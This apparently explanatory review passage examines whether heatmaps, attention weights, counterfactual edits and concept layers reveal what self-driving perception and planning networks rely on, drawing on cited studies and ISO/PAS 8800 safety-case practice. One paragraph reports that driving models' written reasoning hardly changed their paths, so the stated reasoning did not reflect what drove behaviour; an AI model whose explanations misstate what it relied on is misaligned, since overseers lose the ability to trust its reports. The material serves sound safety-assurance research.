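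*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026), a preprint led by the University of Warwick, looks for this problem by comparing heatmaps. The researchers used 96 images from KITTI, a collection of real driving footage, and matching scenes from Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates the same streets in computer graphics and follows the same camera path. Ten image generators, all trained on Virtual KITTI scenes, each produced a synthetic version of every scene. Three networks then processed the real and synthetic images. One predicts a steering angle. The other two, both parts of a model called YOLOP, mark the drivable area of the road and the lane lines.

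The heatmap comes from a counterfactual image, meaning an edited copy of the picture that produces a different output. Starting from the original image *x*, software adjusts the pixels of a copy *x′* to make this quantity as small as possible:

J = (s(x′) − target)² + w × mean|x′ − x| + λ × roughness(x′)

Here *s* is the steering output, or the average probability that the network assigns to "drivable area" or "lane line". The target is 0.1 away from the original output. The first term pushes the output towards the target, the second keeps the edit small, and the third keeps the edited picture smooth. After 60 or 80 rounds of adjustment, software takes the smallest edit that achieved at least 80% of the intended change. If no edit did, it takes the one that changed the output most. The heatmap shows how much each pixel changed, averaged over the three colours:

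map = average over colours of |x′ − x|

The two-pixel unit s = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) illustrates what such a map measures. At (1, 1) the output is 2. The smallest total change that lowers it to 1.9 is a 0.05 reduction in x₁, which gives a map of (0.05, 0). The second pixel gets no score, even though the output depends on it, because the same change to the first pixel lowers the output more. In a real image, the smoothness term spreads the change over neighbouring pixels, but the map still shows an efficient way to alter the output rather than everything the network uses. The altered image also may not resemble anything a car could encounter on a road.

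To compare the maps of a real and a synthetic image, the researchers reduce each to a grid of 16 × 16 cells and average the squared differences:

distance = (1/256) × Σ (real mapᵢ − synthetic mapᵢ)²

A large distance can mean that the evidence moved or that its strength changed. Suppose a map has only four cells, with scores of (0.04, 0.02, 0, 0) for the real image. If the synthetic image gives (0, 0, 0.02, 0.04), the evidence has moved completely and the distance is 0.001. If it gives (0.12, 0.06, 0, 0), the evidence is in the same place and three times as strong, but the distance is 0.002. Safaei and colleagues found that both effects contributed to their results. Changes in strength dominated for the drivable area, and changes in position dominated for steering and lane lines.

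### The planted patch

A distance between heatmaps is useful only if it increases when the network switches to different evidence. To test this, the researchers added a small patch to the upper left of the training images. They trained one copy of the steering network on images in which the patch's brightness encoded the correct steering angle and nothing else predicted it. They trained a second copy on images in which the patch's brightness was unrelated to the angle, so this copy had to keep using the road.

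They then confirmed what each copy relied on. The first copy's output followed the patch almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.99, and hardly varied when they changed the road and kept the patch the same. The second copy's output had a correlation of 0.92 with the original network's output.

For the test they used 60 new images and set the patch to encode the angle that the original network predicted. They measured how well the outputs agreed with

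agreement = exp(−|difference in steering output| / 0.2)

which is 1 for identical outputs. Both copies had an average agreement of 0.66 with the original network, equivalent to a typical difference of about 0.08 in the steering output. Someone comparing only the outputs could not have told which copy was using the patch.

| Network | Share of the map on the patch, relative to chance | Map distance from the original network |
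|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | – |
| Copy that uses the road | 0.7 | 0.00023 |
| Copy that uses the patch | 3.5 | 0.00049 |

Chance is the share of the score that the patch would get if the scores were spread evenly over the image. In all 60 images, the patch's share was more than twice as large in the map of the copy that used the patch as in the map of the copy that used the road.

This is the best evidence for step 3 from these driving studies, because it includes networks that don't use the patch. In the earlier X-ray and dog experiments, heatmaps often highlighted a tag just as strongly when the model didn't use it. Here the heatmaps of the two networks that used the road did not highlight the patch, although the same patch was in their images.

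The patch covers 4.9% of the picture, so at 3.5 times chance it received only about 17% of the total score. The other 83% fell on parts of the picture that this copy had almost stopped using. The patch would still look bright, since its average score was about four times that of the rest of the picture, but the map would mislead an assessor who wanted to know whether the network also used the road.

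The position of the patch also helped, because it was in a corner that contains little information for steering by the road. Safaei and colleagues didn't try a patch on the road, where a wrong cue would be harder to separate from the right evidence. They tried to build a similar test for the drivable-area and lane-line networks, but it didn't work. For those two networks, they could show only that the map distance grew as they added a stronger cue to the image, and almost any visible change could have that effect.

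They also ran the weight randomisation test, working from the output layer towards the input. The rank correlation between the original steering map and the new one fell from 1.00 to a low of 0.44 partway through, and was 0.56 once all the weights were random. The map therefore depends on the trained network, as step 1 requires, but a correlation of 0.56 with the map from a fully randomised network means that much of the pattern comes from the image or the method. For the other two networks, the randomised maps were almost uniform, so the researchers couldn't calculate a meaningful correlation.

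### When the output looks right but the map has moved

The main experiment has 2,880 cases, one for each combination of 96 scenes, ten generators and three networks. Safaei and colleagues ranked the cases by the synthetic image's apparent quality, which combined its visual similarity to the intended picture with the agreement between the outputs. They also ranked the cases by how far the network's evidence had shifted. In 426 cases (14.8%), the image ranked high on apparent quality even though the evidence had shifted a lot.

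If apparent quality and the shift in evidence were unrelated, this would happen in about 13.5% of cases, or 389, so the excess is about 37 cases. This excess is statistically significant in the researchers' test, but the ten synthetic versions of one scene are not independent, which can make a small excess look more certain than it is.

More importantly, the number is far from zero. If matching outputs guaranteed matching evidence, there would be hardly any such cases. The correlations support the same conclusion. If outputs that agreed more were based on more similar evidence, agreement would have a clearly negative correlation with map distance. The correlation was −0.14 for the drivable area, −0.09 for lane lines and +0.22 for steering. On 60 image pairs from two further scenes, all three correlations were between −0.08 and 0.

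But a map distance made of random numbers would also be unrelated to the output and produce about 13.5%. These results could therefore mean either that the evidence shifted in a way output tests miss or that the map distance is mostly noise. The planted patch is evidence against noise for the steering network, but there is no comparable evidence for the lane-line network.

The ranking is relative, so a case that "looks right" may still have low output agreement. Average agreement was only 0.32 for steering, 0.45 for the drivable area and 0.12 for lane lines, on scales where 1 is perfect. Most of the synthetic images changed the networks' outputs considerably, and a lane-line case with an agreement of 0.20 could still rank among the better ones. In these cases, a tester would already have noticed the problem from an ordinary comparison of outputs.

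A small map distance also does not mean that a synthetic image is good. Three of the ten generators failed and produced visibly poor images, but one of these three had the lowest average score for lane lines on a version of the distance that compares object types instead of grid cells. Training the generators to reduce the map distance did not significantly improve on the basic generator for any of the three networks.

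### Two map methods, two lists of suspect scenes

Safaei and colleagues repeated the comparison on the two additional scenes with ordinary gradient maps. For each network, they ranked the same 600 cases by how far the evidence had moved, once using the counterfactual maps and once using the gradient maps. The table shows the rank correlation between the two.

| Network output | Correlation between the two rankings | 95% interval |
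|---|---|---|
| Drivable area | 0.874 | 0.844 to 0.897 |
| Steering | 0.128 | 0.044 to 0.210 |
| Lane lines | 0.109 | 0.028 to 0.188 |

For steering and lane lines, which scenes look suspicious depends largely on the choice of method. If a team had time to examine only the 60 cases with the largest distance under one method, most of them would fall outside the other method's top 60. Two unrelated rankings would share about six of their top 60 cases, and correlations this low would add only a few more.

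Random variation in the counterfactual search doesn't explain the disagreement. When the researchers restarted the search from slightly different points on six images, each network's maps stayed similar, with average rank correlations from 0.82 for steering to 0.93 for lane lines.

The high agreement for the drivable area may be more about the strength of the network's response than about where the evidence is, because the distance for that network mainly reflected how strong the maps were. The low agreement for steering doesn't prove that the counterfactual map is wrong, since it did highlight the planted patch, but it does mean that a tester can't switch to a method that needs less computation and expect the same answer. The researchers treat the distance as a way to screen many scenes, not as a precise measurement for any one generator.

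These findings come from three networks and from single images taken by one camera on a few streets. None of the networks detects pedestrians. The grid would also make pedestrians hard to study, because each cell covers about 78 pixels in width and 24 in height in the original image, and a distant person can be smaller than that. The study examines nothing beyond the network's output, so it doesn't show whether a shift in evidence would change how a car drives.

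### Which objects matter more in simulation

A developer can't tell from the distance between two maps what to fix in the simulator. In a companion paper, *C-DFF*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) used a segmentation model to label each grid cell as road, building, sky and so on. For each label, they averaged the heatmap scores of its cells in each image, then subtracted the real image's average from the synthetic image's. They applied this method to 2,126 pairs of KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2 images.

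Open ground, walls and sky influenced the steering network more in simulated images than in real ones, while traffic signs, trucks and buildings influenced it less. A developer could use this result, for example, to check how the simulator draws the sky. The result is also relevant to step 4 because it helps test whether heatmaps from simulated images also describe the network's behaviour on real ones.

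But the steering result is weak. In a check on 50 simulated images, the search for a counterfactual typically ended 0.40 from its target output, and the researchers regarded 0.08 as close enough. The steering maps in the check therefore usually did not show a change that would have produced the target output. The searches for the other two networks ended well within the limit.

The objects that had more influence in simulation also differed between the two studies. Poles had more influence in simulation for both YOLOP networks in the *C-DFF* paper, but less on average in the later study with the ten image generators. Open ground had more influence for the steering network in the first study, but less on average in the second. The studies used different synthetic images, so both sets of results could be correct. If so, a developer would have to repeat the analysis for every simulator.

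### Attention maps in transformer-based drivers

Researchers often display the attention weights of newer driving models as explanations. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026) is the most direct test of whether these weights show what such a model relies on. The study used PlanT 2.0, which plans a speed and a path from a map of the road and a list of nearby vehicles, pedestrians and other objects, not from camera images. Its attention weights should be easy to interpret, because each object enters the model as a single token, with no background around it.

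The researchers generated more than 80,000 scenes in a simulator. In each scene, they removed one object at a time and recorded how the plan changed:

relevance = max(change in speed / 2.0 m/s, change in path / 1.5 m)

An object counted as relevant if its relevance was above 1. For example, if removing a slow car ahead raises the planned speed by 5 metres per second and moves the path by 0.3 metres, the car's relevance is 2.5. Changing the order of the objects in the list also altered the plan, even though the order is meaningless, so the researchers set the limits high enough that 99% of those changes stayed below them.

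They then tried to identify the relevant objects from attention alone, using the last layer's weights, the sum over all layers, and attention rollout. None of the three methods found all the relevant objects. A setting that found most of them also selected many objects that hardly affected the plan, and a stricter setting missed more of the relevant ones. The last layer's weights did worst. Attention worked well on straight roads with one lane in each direction but less well on roads with several lanes and at junctions, where an explanation would be most useful.

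Removing one object at a time has the same limitation as blacking out one lane line at a time. If two stopped cars block the lane side by side, removing either one alone wouldn't change the plan, so neither counts as relevant, and high attention to both would look like an error. This could explain some of the mistakes that Lusvarghi and Gozalvez attribute to attention, but not why attention missed objects whose removal did change the plan.

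Earlier studies of PlanT were more favourable to attention because they tested plausibility rather than step 3. One gave only the object with the highest attention to a separate rule-based driver and checked whether that driver avoided collisions. Another compared attention with human judgements of which objects were dangerous. Both show that attention tends to pick out objects that a good driver should notice, but neither measured whether those objects affected PlanT's own plan.

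The evidence is thinner for models that use cameras. *VLG-Drive* (2026) reports that the area along the car's expected path received 12.89% of its planner's attention while covering 2.19% of the cells, about six times its share. The other 87% of the attention fell outside the path. Attention also changed with the route command, and the front camera received 59.5% of it when the command was to go straight. These measurements are the steering counterpart of step 2. The researchers tested reliance separately by replacing selected features with the average feature from the same camera and recomputing the path. They concluded from this test that the planner depended on a small number of cells along the route.

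*Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) changes the attention of the model Alpamayo-R1. A detector finds the other road users in the image, and software adds a bias to the model's attention to the corresponding patches. For example, if two patches would each receive a weight of 0.5, adding a bias of 1 to the first before the softmax raises its weight to 0.73 and lowers the second's to 0.27. If the planned path then moves, attention to road users can affect the driving. That result would still not make an ordinary attention map faithful, because attention weights leave out what each patch contributes.

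*CausalDriveBench* (2026) blocked different inputs to two vision-language-action models in a single scene. Removing the written reasoning hardly changed either model's path as long as the camera images and the car's past motion were available. Substituting different reasoning also made little difference, and one of the models, OpenREAD, began to respond to the substituted reasoning only when the camera images were blocked. One scene isn't enough to establish how common this is. Written reasoning still needs the same test as a heatmap, even though a passenger might trust it more.

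## Testing what a model relies on without a heatmap

An assessor who suspects that a pedestrian classifier needs the stripes of a crossing can erase the stripes and run the classifier again. This takes more work than reading a heatmap, but a proof shows that heatmaps from integrated gradients, SHAP and similar methods sometimes can't provide the same answer.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

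Bilodeau and colleagues give the proof in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. They treat using attribution scores as choosing between two statements about a model, such as "the output changes if this feature changes a little" and "the output stays the same". They prove that, for certain attribution methods, no rule that uses only the scores can be guaranteed to choose better than guessing.

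The proof assumes that the method satisfies completeness and linearity, as integrated gradients and SHAP do. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline to the image. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. The proof also assumes that the model could be any member of a fairly rich class, including functions that bend in a few places. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

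As a small example, let *x* be the visibility of the stripes, from 0 (absent) to 1 (as in the photograph), and suppose the stripes add *h(x)* to the "pedestrian" logit, independently of everything else. The table compares three classifiers with different functions *h*.

| | *h(x)* = *x* | *h(x)* = min(1, 2*x*) | *h(x)* = min(3*x*, 2 − *x*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution without stripes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
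| Contribution with the stripes as photographed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score for the stripes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Change in the logit if the stripes fade to 0.9 | −0.1 | 0 | +0.1 |

Linearity separates the stripes from the rest of the picture, and completeness then fixes their score at 1 − 0 = 1. An assessor who sees a score of 1 can't tell whether fading the stripes would lower the logit, raise it or leave it unchanged. Suppose the assessor answers "it changes" with probability *p* whenever the score is 1. The assessor is then right about the first classifier with probability *p* and about the second with probability 1 − *p*. These add up to 1 whatever *p* is, as they would for a coin toss. The general proof also keeps a model's behaviour near the image fixed and changes the function elsewhere until the scores match.

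The theorem is a worst-case result, showing that such models exist within the class but not that a particular driving network is one of them. If the assessor knew that *h* was a straight line, they could work out the effect of a small change from the score of 1. The theorem also doesn't cover plain gradients, because they aren't complete. In this example the gradients are 1, 0 and −1, which correctly describe the effect of a very small change. But erasing the stripes altogether lowers the logit by 1 for all three classifiers, so the score of 1 is correct for that change and the gradient of 0 would be misleading.

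So it matters which change the assessor is asking about. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely, and argue that running the model repeatedly can then do better than many complicated attribution methods. One extra run with the stripes at 0.9 distinguishes these three classifiers.

Two other proofs deal with correlated features, which are common in street scenes. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete, because equally good models can use such features differently. If people and crossings nearly always appear together, one training run may produce a classifier that relies mostly on the person, and the next may produce one that relies mostly on the stripes.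 A faithful ranking therefore has to change from one classifier to the other.

### The two-by-two test

To find out how a classifier handles people away from crossings, a tester can prepare four versions of each street scene: one with a person and a crossing, one with only the person, one with only the crossing, and one with neither. The numbers below, invented for illustration, give the share of 200 scenes in each version for which a classifier outputs "pedestrian".

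| | Crossing | No crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 96% | 62% |
| No person | 18% | 2% |

If a test set contained only people on crossings and empty roads without crossings, in equal numbers, only the 96% and 2% figures would count, and the classifier would score 97%. It scores 84.5% over all four versions.

The classifier relies on the person, who raises the detection rate by 78 percentage points at a crossing and by 60 points elsewhere. This 18-point difference is the interaction between person and crossing. The classifier also relies on the crossing itself, which raises the rate by 34 points when somebody is there and by 16 when nobody is. The most important result for safety is that the classifier misses 38% of the people who are not on a crossing.

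The same table would distinguish two classifiers that integrated gradients can't. If a classifier needs both the person and the stripes, it would have high rates only in the top left cell. If either is enough, it would have high rates everywhere except the bottom right.

Because the versions come from the same scenes, the tester can also see which scenes account for the change. Erasing the crossing might turn 72 of the 192 detections into misses and 4 of the 8 misses into detections, leaving 124 detections in 200 scenes, or 62%. If the 72 lost detections mostly involve dark clothing or distant people, the developer knows what training data to collect. With 200 scenes drawn at random, the 95% confidence interval around 62% is about 55% to 69%, so a tester who wants a precise miss rate needs many more scenes.

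Real photographs of people between crossings and of empty crossings avoid editing faults, but they may differ in other ways. People who cross between parked cars are often partly hidden, which could cause the drop from 96% to 62% even in a classifier that ignores stripes. Matching the photographs for distance, visibility and light makes this less likely. A drop in both real and edited pictures is stronger evidence that the classifier relies on stripes than a drop in only one.

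Swapping the whole background, as in the experiment with birds on sky and dogs on bamboo, tests many cues at once. If the classifier still finds a person pasted into a different street, the tester can rule out the crossing, the road texture and the buildings. If it misses the person, the cause could be any of those cues, or a hard edge or missing shadow around the pasted figure.

### Removing objects from driving scenes

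Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, carried out object removal on a large scale. They took 210 front-camera frames from nuScenes, outlined the objects in each, and used an image generator to replace one object at a time with plausible background. This produced 3,062 pairs of pictures. They then ran the driving model Alpamayo 1 on both pictures of each pair. The model produces several random sample paths for a picture, so they averaged the samples and measured

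deviation = (1/T) Σₜ distance between the two average paths at time *t*

where T is the number of time points. If removing a car moves the average path by 0, 1 and 2 metres at three time points, the deviation is 1 metre.

Many of the results were sensible. A car was the most influential object in 78 scenes, a person in 48 and a traffic light in 41. Removing a red light moved the path by 0.758 metres on average, compared with 0.229 metres for a green one. But in one scene the most influential object was something the detector had labelled a tennis racket.

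The rankings were also unstable. Across three runs with different random seeds, only 39.7% of the objects ranked in the top three stayed there, and 5.7% of all objects kept their exact rank. Panda and colleagues infer that the model rarely relies on a single object. Random variation between the sampled paths could also reorder objects whose effects are small. A tester can measure this variation by running the unedited picture several times. If removing an object moves the path by less than this variation, the result is weak evidence that the model relies on that object.

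Object size also complicates the rankings. The most influential object in a scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, and the second most influential covered 13,932. A bus may rank high because it blocks the road, or because the generator had to fill in a large part of the picture. Testers could estimate the second effect by repainting an equally large stretch of empty road. Panda and colleagues also gave the model one still image and blanked the other cameras, which is not its usual input, so the rankings may not hold for normal driving.

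Manalu and colleagues used a control of this kind when they edited the written reasoning of four driving models. They measured how far the path moved when they changed the meaning of the text, then subtracted how far it moved when they only paraphrased it. They also compared each effect with the effect of blanking the cameras, which puts models with different overall sensitivity on a common scale. The reasoning had only a weak influence on the path.

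### When the edit is at fault

Image editors vary widely in quality. Manalu and colleagues had five people rate three removal methods on a scale from 1 to 5. The best, ObjectClear, averaged 4.61, and the others averaged 3.65 and 3.40. ObjectClear can also remove shadows, reflections and glare outside the object's outline. *CrimEdit* (2025) reports that simple inpainting models often add unwanted objects to the area they fill. In a pedestrian test, the unwanted object might be another person.

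Inserting an object into a photograph is harder than removing one. In *TrafficImag* (2026), a benchmark of edited roadside scenes, the editor GPT Image 2 succeeded in 90.0% of vehicle removals but only 76.7% of insertions. An inserted vehicle needs the right lane, direction, size and lighting, and its wheels have to touch the road. A tester who needs all four versions of a crossing scene is therefore better off starting with a photograph of a person on a crossing and removing things from it.

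Failed edits can make a sound classifier look faulty. Suppose a classifier relies only on the person, but 10% of the edits meant to remove the person leave them visible. The classifier may then output "pedestrian" for those supposedly empty crossings, and the tester could wrongly conclude that it uses the stripes. People have to check the edited pictures before running the model on them, because afterwards it's tempting to reject only the edits that gave unwelcome results.

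Many cars also carry lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. If a tester erases a pedestrian from the camera image but leaves the lidar data unchanged, a model that still brakes may be responding correctly to the lidar. *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025) describes a method that inserts an object into both the camera image and the lidar data. The user supplies a picture of the object and a three-dimensional box for its position.

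### Generated counterfactual images

A two-by-two test covers only the features the tester chose. A counterfactual generator searches for an edit that changes the model's output, so in principle it could find a cue that nobody suspected. *SAFE* (Samadi, Shirian and colleagues, 2023) presents one for a classifier that labels a street scene "move forward" or "stop/slow down".

Their generator receives a photograph, its Grad-CAM map and the output it should bring about. It learns to produce realistic pictures that lead to this output, and pays a penalty for changing pixels that Grad-CAM scored low:

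penalty = average of |x − x′| × (1 − s)

Here *x* is the original picture, *x′* is the edited one and *s* is the Grad-CAM score. Changing a pixel by 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.05 where the score is 0.9, and 0.45 where it is 0.1.

The edited pictures changed the classifier's output in 93.8% of cases, compared with about 56% and 55% for two general image-translation models. The reported rates for STEEX and OCTET, two earlier counterfactual generators for driving scenes, were higher, at 97.3% and 96.1%, but their pictures were less realistic by standard measures. It is unclear whether a heavier penalty kept the edited picture closer to the original. Samadi and colleagues write that it did, but the average pixel change rose from 0.021 to 0.026 when they raised the penalty's weight from 1 to 5.

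In one example, the generator turned a "stop" scene into a "go" scene by fading out a pedestrian and a yellow vehicle and turning a street sign into a green traffic light. Samadi and colleagues take such pictures as evidence that the classifier had learned to focus on relevant features. But the generator made all three changes at once, and any of them could have changed the output. The penalty also pushed the edits towards the places that Grad-CAM had highlighted, so their position is not independent evidence. If Grad-CAM highlighted a pedestrian that the classifier ignored, the generator would still tend to edit the pedestrian, and could change the output through a faint pattern it added there.

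One check would be to retrain the generator with a map that doesn't depend on the classifier, such as a fixed blob or the output of an edge detector. If the edits still changed the classifier's output in about 94% of cases, the success rate would be weak evidence that the Grad-CAM map was right. To find out what the classifier relies on, a tester should also apply the three edits separately.

### Cues that nobody varied

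Research tests leave out many possible cues, usually for practical reasons. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, a detector lists the objects in a scene, a vision-language model proposes at most one edit, and the software rejects any edit that isn't on a fixed list. Manalu and colleagues removed objects mentioned in the driving model's written reasoning, so they didn't test any object that influenced the path but wasn't mentioned. *SparseWAM* used only daytime frames. A model could pass all these tests and still depend on wet asphalt or street lighting.

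Testing every combination of cues is impractical, because ten cues that can each be present or absent give 1,024 versions of a single scene. A developer can shorten the list by counting which features appear together with people in the training data. Suppose 95% of the people are on crossings and 50% are in daylight, and 50% of the pictures without people are also in daylight. The crossing is then the more urgent test. Counting works only for features that someone has labelled or that software can recognise.

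Even a well-made intervention can't prove that a model is wrong to rely on a cue. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that many attribution methods and counterfactual explanations give importance to variables that have no statistical association with what the model is meant to predict. Suppose one part of an image contains glare from the sun plus any person present, and another part contains only the glare. A good classifier would subtract the second from the first. Changing the second part then changes the output, so the classifier relies on it, although glare alone doesn't indicate whether a person is there. Training the classifier to ignore that part would make it less accurate.

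### The Concept-Wrapper Network

Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional built named concepts into a driving model and called the result the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues described it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published the work in 2026.

A learned planner first condenses its input into an internal summary, which is a list of numbers. CW-Net inserts a classifier that turns this summary into scores for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The last part of the planner then has to use the concept scores to choose a path:

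summary = encoder(scene)

concept scores = classifier(summary)

path = final layers(concept scores)

A display can show the concepts while the car is driving. The researchers designed CW-Net to imitate the decisions of existing planners, and its training data contained 130 million labelled examples, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) reports that CW-Net's driving performance was within 1% of leading planners. Tomov, one of the researchers, works at Motional.

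The road tests used an earlier, experimental planner with known gaps. In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. The researchers removed the cone, but the car still stopped. This intervention ruled out the cone as the cause. The display then indicated a stopped vehicle ahead, though there was none. Removing objects could never have produced this explanation, because there was no vehicle to remove. To test that explanation directly, an engineer could set the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero and see whether the planned stop disappeared.

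In the second test, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist. The driver assumed the planner was responding to the cyclist, but CW-Net indicated that it wasn't, and the driver became more careful. Later analysis showed that the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency braking system had stopped the car. Tomov adds that the car had detected the cyclist correctly, so the fault was in the planner.

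Direct tests can also mislead in the cyclist case. If an assessor removes the cyclist and the car drives on, the result shows that the car as a whole relies on the cyclist, but it could lead the assessor to credit the planner with what the emergency brake did. To avoid this, the assessor has to record the planner's own path before any backup system changes it.

Kenny and colleagues also ran online simulation studies with non-experts, using driving situations recorded in Las Vegas. MIT News reports that the explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what the car would do. In the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, heatmaps gave only very limited help with prediction, but the tasks were too different to compare the results directly.

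### How faithful the concepts are

The researchers call CW-Net's explanations "causally faithful". The design supports this in one specific sense, because if the final layers receive only the concept scores, a change in the scene can affect the path only by changing those scores. But the design doesn't guarantee that a score measures the concept it is labeled with. MIT News reports that the large training set lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings.

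High overall accuracy can hide errors on rare concepts. Suppose a cyclist is close by in 10 of 1,000 scenes, and the classifier detects 9 of them but also reports a cyclist nearby in 40 scenes where there is none. It classifies 95.9% of the scenes correctly, but about four in five of its cyclist reports are false, so a driver who sees "close to cyclist" has little reason to think a cyclist is close.

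An explanation that misdescribes the scene may still accurately report what the model relied on. In the cone test, the planner apparently stopped because of the concept "approaching stopped vehicle", even though that concept didn't match the road. An assessor who only compares the concepts with scene labels can't tell whether the planner misjudged the scene or the concept has the wrong name.

Scores can also carry information that the display leaves out. Suppose the score for "close to cyclist" is usually 0.1 but rises to 0.3 beside a parked bicycle, and the display shows only scores above 0.5. The final layers could learn to slow the car at 0.3. The path would still depend only on the concept scores, but the display would not show the driver why the car braked.

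The claim of causal faithfulness applies to the planner with CW-Net inside it. It extends to the original planner only to the extent that the two behave alike, and planners whose average performance differs by less than 1% can still differ much more in rare situations. If two planners behave differently in half of all encounters with cyclists, and these encounters are 1% of driving, they differ in only 0.5% of driving overall.

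CW-Net also can't resolve the zebra-crossing problem, because its planner receives detected objects, not camera pixels. If the perception model misses a person who isn't on a crossing, the planner receives no information about that person, and concept scores can't show what the perception model relied on. CW-Net gives evidence about whether a planner relies on a cyclist the car has already detected, but the perception model needs a separate test.

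### Vision networks built to be interpretable

Some networks that work directly on pixels also have an explanation built into their calculation. The Hindered Transformer is one example, and the networks that Rudin describes, which compare parts of a photograph with stored examples, are another. B-cos networks, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2022, replace the weighted sum in each unit with

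output = (w·x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1)

Here *w* is the list of weights scaled to length 1, cos(x, w) measures how closely the input x matches the weights, and B is a number above 1. A unit responds strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights, so training encourages the weights to resemble patterns in the images. For any one image, all the layers' calculations combine into a single weighted sum of the pixel values, and the heatmap shows the terms of this sum.

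The heatmap's values then add up exactly to the output, but they don't predict how removing a pixel changes it. For example, a unit with B = 2 and weights (0.6, 0.8) that receives two pixels of brightness 1 outputs about 1.39, and the heatmap gives the pixels 0.59 and 0.79. Setting the second pixel to zero lowers the output by 1.03, to 0.36, rather than by 0.79, because the input now matches the weights less well and the first pixel's contribution shrinks too.

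*Sum-of-Parts* proposes networks that learn groups of features and score each group. This suits correlated features, such as a person and the crosswalk stripes beneath them, which could share one score. That score wouldn't show whether the person alone was enough for the network's prediction, so a tester would still have to erase the stripes and run the network again.

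## What heatmaps can contribute to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer writes it, and an assessor looks for weaknesses in it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) mentions a safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that uses machine learning to detect pedestrians. A heatmap could serve as evidence in such a case, but the developer first has to say which claim it supports.

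### From the top claim down to the evidence

The top claim might be that a pedestrian detector is acceptably safe within its operational design domain. The developer breaks this claim into smaller ones until a test result or a record can support each one. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for perception, recommends that the steps between claims be deductive, so that the smaller claims together guarantee the larger one. Generalising from test results is acceptable only at the lowest level, where evidence supports a claim directly.

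For example, if the detector finds at least 95% of people on crossings and at least 95% of people elsewhere, it follows by deduction that it finds at least 95% of people overall. Test results on a random sample from each group support the claim about that group by induction.

A heatmap shows that the detector uses the person only if four conditions hold: the map depends on the trained model and on the class, it highlights what the model relies on, the images are representative, and the people reading the map are competent. An assurance case states its assumptions explicitly, according to the ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1 definition quoted in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024). A developer who includes a heatmap should therefore write out these conditions as separate claims and give the evidence for each, so that the assessor can see which claims have none.

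| Claim | Evidence that can support it | What heatmaps can add |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds enough people in the specified conditions | Results on independent test images | Nothing directly |
| It finds people who are not on a crossing | Real and edited pictures without crossings | Ideas about which other features to vary |
| The developer searched for unknown wrong cues | A record of the search and of how often it misses planted cues | Part of the search |
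| A monitor warns of failures in time | Driving tests of the monitor | Input to the monitor |

### What standards and regulations ask for

Two international standards cover most of the safety work on a car's electronics. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a failed chip or a programming error. ISO 21448 deals with situations that a system can't handle even when it works as designed, such as low sun shining into a camera. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both to AI. According to its introduction, the uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements. Developers have to build a safety argument for each project instead.

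ISO/PAS 8800 treats explainability as a safety-related property in an annex that gives guidance, not requirements. Another guidance annex covers measures for designing and training AI systems. In a 2024 draft, its safety measures for training included the heading "Attention or saliency maps". This gives developers a reason to consider heatmaps while they build a model, but it doesn't make heatmaps acceptable evidence that the finished model is safe. The project's own argument has to show why they should be accepted as evidence.

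Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through a safety argument for a stop-sign detector. The detector must find stop signs on the car's path in 95% of frames in which a sign is within 80 metres, and place them within 1.2 metres of their true position. The developer turns these requirements into a minimum score for the model and a list of conditions in which it must reach that score, including rain, fog, glare and partly hidden signs. People who took no part in development then assemble the images for the final test, and every test needs a pass or fail criterion.

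The specification also calls for evidence that gives "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". Heatmaps fit most naturally into this part of the argument, because reliance on a spurious cue would be an unintended property. But it is difficult to show absence with heatmaps, because a clean map is informative only if a fault would have shown up in it.

Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, asked whether explanation methods produce the kind of evidence that safety documents call for. They derived 19 criteria from documents including ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS, a six-stage guide to safety assurance for machine learning. For example, one criterion, from ISO 21448, requires a list of the conditions that trigger a failure. Another, from ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS, requires a chain of causes leading from such a condition to dangerous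 behaviour. They then scored six methods on whether their output could meet each criterion, assuming the method worked perfectly.

Grad-CAM did worst, meeting 2 criteria, partly meeting 3 and failing 14. It colours regions of an image but doesn't show how causes lead to effects, so no improvement in the map's accuracy could turn it into a causal chain. SHAP failed 9 criteria and counterfactual explanations failed 7. Only structural causal models, which combine a diagram of variables and arrows with equations for how a change in one variable affects the others, failed none.

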